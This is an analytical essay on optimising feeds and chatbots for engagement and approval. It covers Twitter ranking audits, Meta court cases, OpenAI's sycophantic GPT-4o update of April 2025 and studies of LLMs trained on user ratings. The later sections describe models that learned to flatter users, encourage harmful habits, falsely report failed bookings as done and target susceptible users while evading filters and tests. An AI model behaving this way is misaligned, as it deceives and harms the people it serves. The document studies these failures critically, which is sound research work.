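Comparisons before and after an update can't easily separate the effects of ranking from everything else that changed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together.

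The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
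| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The engagement-based ranking picked tweets that people liked slightly better overall, so engagement carries some information about what they want. For political tweets, it did worse than showing the latest ones, which an overall average alone would have hidden.

The researchers also tried ranking by what people said they wanted, choosing the ten best-rated of each person's roughly twenty tweets. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking. But this method has its own fault, because nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The result improved when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, though a pool of twenty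 tweets is tiny compared with what Twitter can choose from.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also reported their feelings straight after reading each tweet, so the audit can't show whether the effects last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election suggest that they may not. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, three months of altered feeds changed what people saw and how much they engaged, but did not notably change their political attitudes. However, those experiments altered only the feeds of consenting participants, so the Polish party would have had the same reasons to write negative posts throughout. Experiments of this kind can't measure the harm caused by that incentive.

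### Estimating value from behaviour

A company can't survey its users about every post, so it has to infer value from what they do. Facebook gave each action a fixed number of points. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) instead estimated the probability that a user values a tweet, given everything the user did with it.

Researchers studying Twitter assumed that people almost never value a tweet on which they press "See less often", and used the button to interpret other actions. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose people press it on 1% of the tweets they don't value, whatever else they do with them, and never on tweets they do value. If they press it on 0.2% of the tweets they retweet and 0.6% of the tweets they click, then they don't value 20% of the tweets they retweet and 60% of those they click. In Twitter's data from millions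 of users, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click.

The full method lets the chance of pressing the button depend on other actions as well. It estimates this dependence by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with algorithmic ones, assuming that people value more of the algorithmic ones. The researchers warn that this can go wrong if the algorithm has long been optimised for clicks, because people may then click its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

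They also declined to judge their method by whether it raised engagement, since that would assume that engagement reflects value, which they doubted. The method's main advantage is that a company has to say what it means by value and can then debate that definition. But the method misses whatever the "See less often" button misses, and people who enjoy a quarrel are unlikely to press the button on it.

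### The defence of engagement

*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that social media executives mainly want long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. Critics often write instead as if the companies cared about clicks for their own sake. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising the time people spent watching. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Facebook pushes down posts that beg for comments and headlines that withhold information, and in most cases this also improved retention in its experiments. Individual teams still often get short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

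Judging by people's behaviour, ranking by engagement also seems better than not ranking at all. Cunningham reports that experiments typically find 1–9% more daily users in the long run with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. When Meta gave people chronological feeds for three months in 2020, they spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of political content they saw rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, so turning off ranking doesn't necessarily make a feed calmer. The difference in time spent doesn't prove that ranked feeds are better, because people would also spend longer on a feed that was just harder to put down. But the Twitter audit found a small overall preference for ranked tweets, which also favours ranking.

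Cunningham accepts that engagement is a poor guide to anything people can't judge at a glance. Suppose honest publishers choose their most clickable headline from the true ones, and dishonest publishers choose theirs from all possible headlines. The most-clicked headlines will then be false more often than the average headline. Readers can learn some scepticism, but the problem persists because they can't perfectly tell true headlines from false ones. Jokes don't have this problem, because a reader who laughs has already had the benefit.

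Optimising for retention reduces clickbait, because disappointed people leave. It helps much less with abuse, nudity and extreme partisanship, which Cunningham says often keep people coming back. Companies that have asked users about such content have often been disappointed to find that users don't much mind it. If those answers are sincere, retention may measure people's preferences quite well. The objection to such content would then have to be about its effects on other people, which a better measure of what each user wants wouldn't remove.

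### What courts have made of it

In November 2025 Judge Boasberg ruled in a US antitrust case that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not hold an illegal monopoly. SpaceDaily reports his finding that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. They spend most of the rest watching videos that an algorithm picks. Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* quotes his conclusion that, whatever users say they want, Meta is "giving its customers what they want". Kleinberg and colleagues reject this inference from behaviour to preference. It may be right in this case, but the published opinion blacks out the results of the Meta experiments he relied on, so outsiders can't check whether those experiments measured anything besides use.

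Cases about young users have gone against Meta. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by making their services addictive, and in June 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The same month, a federal judge allowed 29 states to pursue similar claims, according to Mion's *Judge lets states pursue claims* (2026). Meta then agreed to pay up to $18 billion to end that trial, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026), though a settlement isn't a finding that the states were right. In August, a judge fined Meta $567 million for creating a nuisance and told it to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating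 'Nuisance'* (2026).

Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company tries to increase teenagers' sessions rather than their time in the app, though time has been rising too. Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as a metric for Bing, and the crisps model gives some support for using it in feeds, because in that model the forward-looking self decides whether to visit. But a notification can lead a teenager to open the app with as little thought as they give to watching the next video, and the 29 states named push notifications among the features that Meta built to keep children on its apps. A company that counts return visits, as chatbot companies also do, would need to know how many of them the user decided to make.

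## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI was one of the chatbot companies counting return visits at the time. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short explanation that week and a longer one on 2 May. In November, The New York Times published an investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts match in outline but differ on how much OpenAI's staff had noticed before the launch.

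### OpenAI's account

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after adding the model to ChatGPT. To make an update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

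Staff tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. They also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The only bad sign came from "vibe checks", OpenAI's term for having experienced staff talk to a new model. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off.

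Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

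OpenAI says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a reported exchange in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

OpenAI said the combined changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal, based on user ratings, probably made the problem worse because such ratings can favour agreeable replies. The company did not say what the primary signal was or how much weight any signal had.

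### What The New York Times added

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a competition between versions that is missing from OpenAI's explanations. Engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on users, and a version that staff called HH clearly won. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily.

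Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some of his colleagues objected because they were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people as research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

A team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member of the team said HH seemed off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

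This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. Perhaps the company meant only that sycophancy wasn't on the list of things testers had to check. But if the employees remember correctly, OpenAI launched the update after the people responsible for the chatbot's tone had identified the fault by name. That would be a worse failure than the one OpenAI described, because managers would have learned nothing from a new sycophancy test that their staff weren't already telling them.

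The reporters also found problems with the version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG. It dated from late March, and OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But when HH failed, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and those updates included GG. Withdrawing HH therefore removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it.

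HH, the April update, was public for less than a week. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, some over weeks or months, so HH alone can't explain most of these cases. The cases don't prove that GG caused the crises, since some people might have become ill anyway, but they make it hard to treat the April update as a brief accident that ended with the rollback.

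### Training and selection

HH must have learned to flatter during training, because an A/B test can only be used to choose among existing models. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked, which fits the company's own suspicion of the thumbs ratings.

HH then beat the other finalists in the A/B test. Neither account describes those other candidates, so we can't tell how much this selection mattered. If OpenAI had trained them all on the same ratings, they may all have been sycophantic, and the test only picked the one users liked most. If some were less sycophantic, the test led OpenAI to release a more sycophantic model than it could have.

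Developers' attention to daily active users also played a part, over a longer period. The Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, says the shift to user feedback greatly increased GPT-4o's daily active users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". According to passages of the report quoted in ziyunli's blog post of the same title, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Engineers kept using such signals in later updates because the model was popular, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

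This history helps to explain why GG was sycophantic too. It also complicates the common belief that OpenAI first trained on approval in April 2025. OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company teaches its models partly with thumbs ratings, as if this were routine, whereas its later, longer explanation presents the ratings as an additional reward in the April update. Both can be true if the ratings were previously used in another way, such as to help staff choose training examples, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

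The Journal also reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. Approval would be expected to rise while ability stayed flat if the model had learned to charm people, but also if it had learned to explain the same knowledge more clearly and kindly. The comparison is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle which happened.

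### What each signal missed

OpenAI's two explanations point to different faults in the thumbs ratings. OpenAI first said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which is construct underrepresentation. In its later, longer explanation, it said that users' feedback can favour agreement, which is construct-irrelevant variance.

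To correct this, OpenAI said it would weigh "long-term user satisfaction" heavily. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH also did well on daily returns, so a longer-term measure based mostly on return visits might have favoured it too.

OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of quality. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that people coming back shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to." But people the chatbot has convinced they have a cosmic mission also come back, probably more often than people who use it to fix spreadsheets.

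An A/B test would reveal little of this. For example, if 100,000 people tried a new version and 100 of them became obsessed, going from three days of use a week to seven, the average would rise by only 0.004 days a week per user. Nobody would notice such a small change, and it would be in the direction the company wants. Breaking the results down by type of user wouldn't help much if the analysts still counted more visits as better, because the people in most trouble would look like the most satisfied customers.

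Public votes gave no warning about GG either. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the late-March version went straight to second place on LM Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two answers. Some of that success was probably deserved, since OpenAI's notes for the update, reproduced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), list clearer replies, smoother coding and closer attention to instructions. But thumbs ratings, paired comparisons and LM Arena all record what people like on reading an answer, so agreement between them confirms only that people like it. They can't serve as audit measures for one another, just as the maths and reading scores on the Texas state test couldn't.

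OpenAI's fixed test questions covered personality but were not, in the company's words, "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy. A sycophantic model could still answer maths questions correctly.

The vibe check was the only part of the review that worked, but one success doesn't show that OpenAI should always trust its testers over its metrics. Nobody outside the company knows how often the same testers had said that a model felt off and then seen it do well. Their track record matters because a team that objects to every update will also object to the bad ones. Still, these testers could describe what was wrong, which is more useful than a vague sense of unease.

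Once HH was public, users noticed the problem almost immediately because, unlike the people in the A/B test, they could compare notes. The chatbot's praise for a business plan may seem sincere to the person who wrote the plan, but it looks ridiculous once people learn that the chatbot also said a café selling soggy cereal "has potential". The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes people baiting the chatbot with absurd questions and posting the results. The users who complained were OpenAI's most vocal, though, and may not have been typical. Quite possibly, the average user still liked HH when OpenAI withdrew it.

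### One bad metric or several changes

In its longer explanation, OpenAI says that each change "had looked beneficial individually", but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. If the combination was the cause, no single metric was at fault, including the thumbs ratings, and the lesson is to test changes together.

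This has some merit. GG was already too sycophantic before the April changes, so the new reward can't have been the only cause. A chatbot that remembers a user's hopes and grievances has more to flatter them about. OpenAI has also seen the training records, which its critics haven't.

But the claim that each change looked beneficial is weak evidence, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Any of the changes could have made the model somewhat more flattering without affecting the results. Suppose a frank reply starts with a reward 0.08 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.03. After two changes the frank reply is still 0.02 ahead, but after the third the flattering reply is 0.01 ahead and training starts to favour it. Measuring the gap after each change would have shown that all three contributed equally.

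The explanation also assumes the fault in the approval signals that it seems to deny. If the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, something else must have been pushing the model towards it, and ratings that favour agreement are the obvious candidate. The mixture of changes may explain why the shift happened in April rather than in March or June, but the fault in the approval signals better explains why the model became flattering rather than, say, rude.

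OpenAI could settle much of this by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version is. It has published no such comparison, and it called its own diagnosis an "early assessment". For now, the most likely explanation is that approval signals pushed the model towards sycophancy and the other changes, including the weaker primary signal, allowed this to happen.

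### Whether anyone could have named it beforehand

Sycophancy was an easy failure to predict. According to the Times, a researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Fortune reported that OpenAI's own rules for its models, the Model Spec, already said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

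Agreement and praise would have been near the top of any list of ways to earn a thumbs-up. From such a list, the team could have predicted that the chatbot would praise users' ideas and take their side, even when the users were wrong or unwell. That prediction would have given the team a good reason to finish the sycophancy tests, which were already under way, before adding the new reward.

Predicting the size of the effect was much harder. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update and didn't proactively announce it. It had trained on users' preferences before without this kind of public outcry, and a small shift in weights can change which reply gets the higher reward, as the business-plan example showed. Staff could reasonably have expected some extra flattery and still been surprised by HH. But that uncertainty was a reason to measure the behaviour before launch, which did not require forecasting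 how strong it would be.

The names people gave the behaviour may have made it harder to see. In release notes quoted by BGR, OpenAI described the April version as "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. Model Behavior had complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. These could easily be descriptions of the same habit by people who wanted it and people who had spent time with it. Messick's point about test names applies here, since a high score sounds like an achievement if the measure is called "proactive" but not if it is called "won't let the user go".

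Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was drawing on the company's experience in 2020 with Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends. Some users became attached to them, and OpenAI staff argued over whether to allow it. The people choosing rewards in 2025 may not have been part of that argument, and so may not have known what the company had learned from it.

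### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Many users found the new model cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four of them told the Times that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal honestly, for instance with faster answers or useful new features. But Turley blamed the shortfall on a model that OpenAI had deliberately made less validating, which gave staff a reason to try to increase usage by making it warmer again.

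In December, Altman sent a "code red" memo asking for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that these signals include one-click feedback, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on it. He may be right. OpenAI by then had tests for sycophancy that it had lacked in April, and such tests may make an otherwise dangerous reward useful. The company wanted to try because its earlier use of these signals had, according to the same report, brought in so many users.

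In March 2026, OpenAI said it had reduced a related habit, "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", in a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant. A model rewarded for longer conversations would learn to end replies this way, but OpenAI didn't say in the release note where the habit came from, and the model could have picked it up from clickbait in its training text.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). That figure is weak evidence of how much people liked the model, since by then only subscribers could select it. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives another reason: officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Some users protested that it had helped them through despair, and one man credited it with talking him out of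 suicide. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that outside developers could keep using the model in their own products.

The courts are now considering what OpenAI intended. In early 2026, a California judge coordinated 13 suits over ChatGPT. *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, a group that represents plaintiffs, says these cases arise from GPT-4o. Eight states filed their own suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, but also present sycophancy as evidence that the company was working to increase engagement and make users dependent. These remain allegations, and OpenAI says that it has safeguards for sensitive conversations and continues to improve them.

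Neither OpenAI's explanations nor the newspapers' reporting shows that anyone at the company intended to build a sycophantic model. A training process that rewards approval can produce one without anyone intending it, and the states investigating OpenAI may find intent harder to prove than harm. Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* reports that a subpoena in June 2026 asked the company for documents on engagement, retention and its models' sycophancy. If those include the A/B results for the versions that lost to HH, they would show whether OpenAI had a franker model ready to launch and passed it over, which the published accounts leave unclear.

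## Experiments with models trained or selected on approval

Researchers outside OpenAI have tested the effect of training on approval in their own models, usually by changing one reward and keeping the rest of the training the same. They find that it teaches flattery, along with some useful habits, but that a model can also be sycophantic before any training on approval. OpenAI has never published a comparison that separates the effect of users' ratings on GPT-4o from its other changes in April 2025.

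### Training on hearts and ratings

Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on their predictor of hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from Meta AI's users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one, from about 1 to 1.28 per thousand replies. Helpfulness scores, from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 4% and 16%. Some of that fall may have happened because more weight on hearts left less for helpfulness, rather than because the two rewards conflicted. The researchers found that the two mostly favoured the same replies.

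The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful, and gained most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions, presumably because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. A chatbot trained for session length would probably learn to ask more. The predictor distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, so its part of the reward did little to discourage cheerful but false answers.

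Only a few users give hearts. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot answers in 2023. They trained a small Llama model on those ratings, and two years later 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which. The four were the original model, the original with a description of the participant in its instructions, a model trained on everybody's ratings, and a model trained to adapt to each person's ratings. People chose an opening reply from one of the two trained models 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

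An automated grader then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training had raised sycophancy by 0.5 points, relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. After controlling for length, an extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more points on participants' 100-point ratings, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Both weights in the earlier formula, S = aV + cX, therefore seem to be positive, because ratings rose most with concrete, tailored answers but also rose with flattery. The grader was itself a language model, and half a point on a ten-point scale is a modest change, but real people provided both the ratings used in training and the ratings of the trained models.

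### How much of the agreement comes from preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that human preferences reward sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the workers' choices from the features. Other things being equal, workers were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and matching those beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers had an advantage too.

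The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the agreeing answers, because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections explained nothing. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

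Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, went back to HH-RLHF and two other datasets to examine whether the user was right, which the 2023 analysis had left open. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

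| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the part of a user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (paid annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, people often preferred agreement when the user had the facts right, as they should. But if most users in the training data are right, agreeing is a good way to earn reward, and a model may go on agreeing with users who are wrong.

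Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using copies that the developers had published after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a computer can check and doesn't involve user approval. During that stage, the share of opinion questions on which the model OLMo 3 sided with the user rose from 82% to 94%.

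This is good evidence that approval is not the only source of sycophancy. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, because none of the three models is a commercial chatbot trained on feedback from hundreds of millions of users. The example answers may also have come from chatbots that had learned from people's preferences, in which case preferences would still be partly responsible. The model in the PRISM-X experiment had already been through all the usual training stages, yet it became more sycophantic when the researchers trained it on ratings. Approval seems to strengthen the sycophancy that models already have, by an amount that depends on who gives the approval and what they are asked to judge.

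### What voters reward on a public leaderboard

The largest figure in the table, +23.4, comes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena). Visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and companies and journalists often cite the resulting ranking as a measure of quality. When moral or interpersonal claims were wrong, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin. The preference grew from 7.8 points on claims of little consequence to 16.3 on serious ones.

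Shapira and colleagues conjectured that raters would reward agreement more when they had written the question themselves. The contrast between Arena's visitors and the paid workers fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways. The two answers in an Arena comparison also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won for another reason, such as being better written.

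Longer answers also win more votes. In the PRISM-X experiment, each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, so a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 61% of the time. The models trained on ratings wrote opening replies that were 71 characters longer on average, so a developer who tunes a model on votes can expect it to climb a leaderboard partly by writing more. GPT-4o ranked second on LM Arena in late March 2025, a month before the update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI had trained it on much the same kind of judgement that the leaderboard uses, users' choices between pairs of answers, though the ranking doesn't prove that the company was aiming at the leaderboard.

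An analyst can add answer length to the statistical model that turns votes into a ranking, and so estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. When Kirk and colleagues did this, the model trained on everybody's ratings lost much of its advantage, but the model that adapted to each person kept a significant lead. Correcting for length can also go too far, since some longer answers win because they contain more useful content.

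Correcting for agreement is much harder than correcting for length, because somebody has to decide whether the user was right, whereas a computer can count characters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend improving the votes themselves by recruiting a more representative group of people and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting. This would probably help a company assembling training data, but it is less practical for a public website that relies on votes from whoever visits.

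### Selecting replies that keep people talking

Published experiments that optimise engagement are rarer. The clearest early one comes from Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) changed how the chatbot chose its replies without changing its training. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidates, a second model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

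The researchers built three scoring models from records of past conversations. One predicted whether the user would carry on talking, one whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and one whether both would happen. In a 30-day A/B test on new users, they compared chatbots using each model with one that used none.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
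|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version selected for longer conversations produced the longest ones, but it kept the fewest users of the three versions. A company that used session length to judge retention would have picked the wrong version. Bing's engineers had found a similar problem when worse search results led users to search more.

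Chai's scoring model learned very little from users' approval. Users gave four stars out of four to 84% of the replies they rated, and training the model to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Training it to predict which replies would avoid a one-star rating lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

Irvine and colleagues measured whether users stayed, and called engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimise. Their paper is good evidence that even light selection can increase use, but it contains almost no evidence about how that use affected people. It doesn't report whether users were happier or lonelier after a month, whether they wanted to spend that much time on the app, or what the winning replies had in common. A scoring model could have raised retention by choosing funnier stories or by choosing replies that made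 users feel guilty for leaving. The paper gives only relative gains in retention, so a reader can't tell whether 30% means three more users in every hundred or fifteen, and a few figures are missing, with an "X" left in their place.

### Singling out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked directly at the behaviour a model learns from approval. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users. In most settings, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new model until the ratings stopped rising.

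They did this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in each of them, often within a few rounds:

- **Therapy talk.** Users described a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and the model learned to encourage them. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicine from work, the trained model called it "a temporary loan".
- **Booking help.** The model tried to book a flight or a table with a tool that always failed, which the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go.
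- **Advice on risky actions.** Users were unsure whether to try something such as smoking or skipping their medication. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** The model learned to guess the user's politics from the question and agree strongly, however extreme the view.

In these runs every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their bad habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice.

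An invented example shows why so few are enough. Suppose the susceptible 2% of users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 7.92. Encouraging everyone earns only 2.14, but encouraging only the 2% earns 8.02. A developer might reasonably take the 0.1 rise in the average for a small improvement. In training, however, encouragement scores five points more than honest advice in each conversation with a susceptible user, and the model loses no points in other conversations by encouraging only these users.

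In another version, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to tell the two groups apart even faster than when the notes used the word "gullible". When both groups sent identical opening messages and the model had to work out the difference by talking to them, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of the rest.

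### Where the safeguards fell short

The researchers mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but this made little difference to the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, which the filter could detect, and learned to talk users out of travelling. The filter's instructions stated that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding one counted as deception, but it still let through many conversations in which the model did this.

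Standard tests barely detected the problem. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on a test of toxic language and two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, which use quiz questions and requests for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Safety training improved the models' test scores but did not make them much safer in therapy conversations, so a company relying on these tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

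The models carried their habits over to new topics, and sometimes to a different setting, so narrow behaviour can't be the only reason the tests failed. None of the tests included a user who wanted permission to gamble. A developer could have detected the more obvious harm by having a language model read conversations like those used in training, but outside testers seldom have access to such conversations.

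### What simulated users can establish

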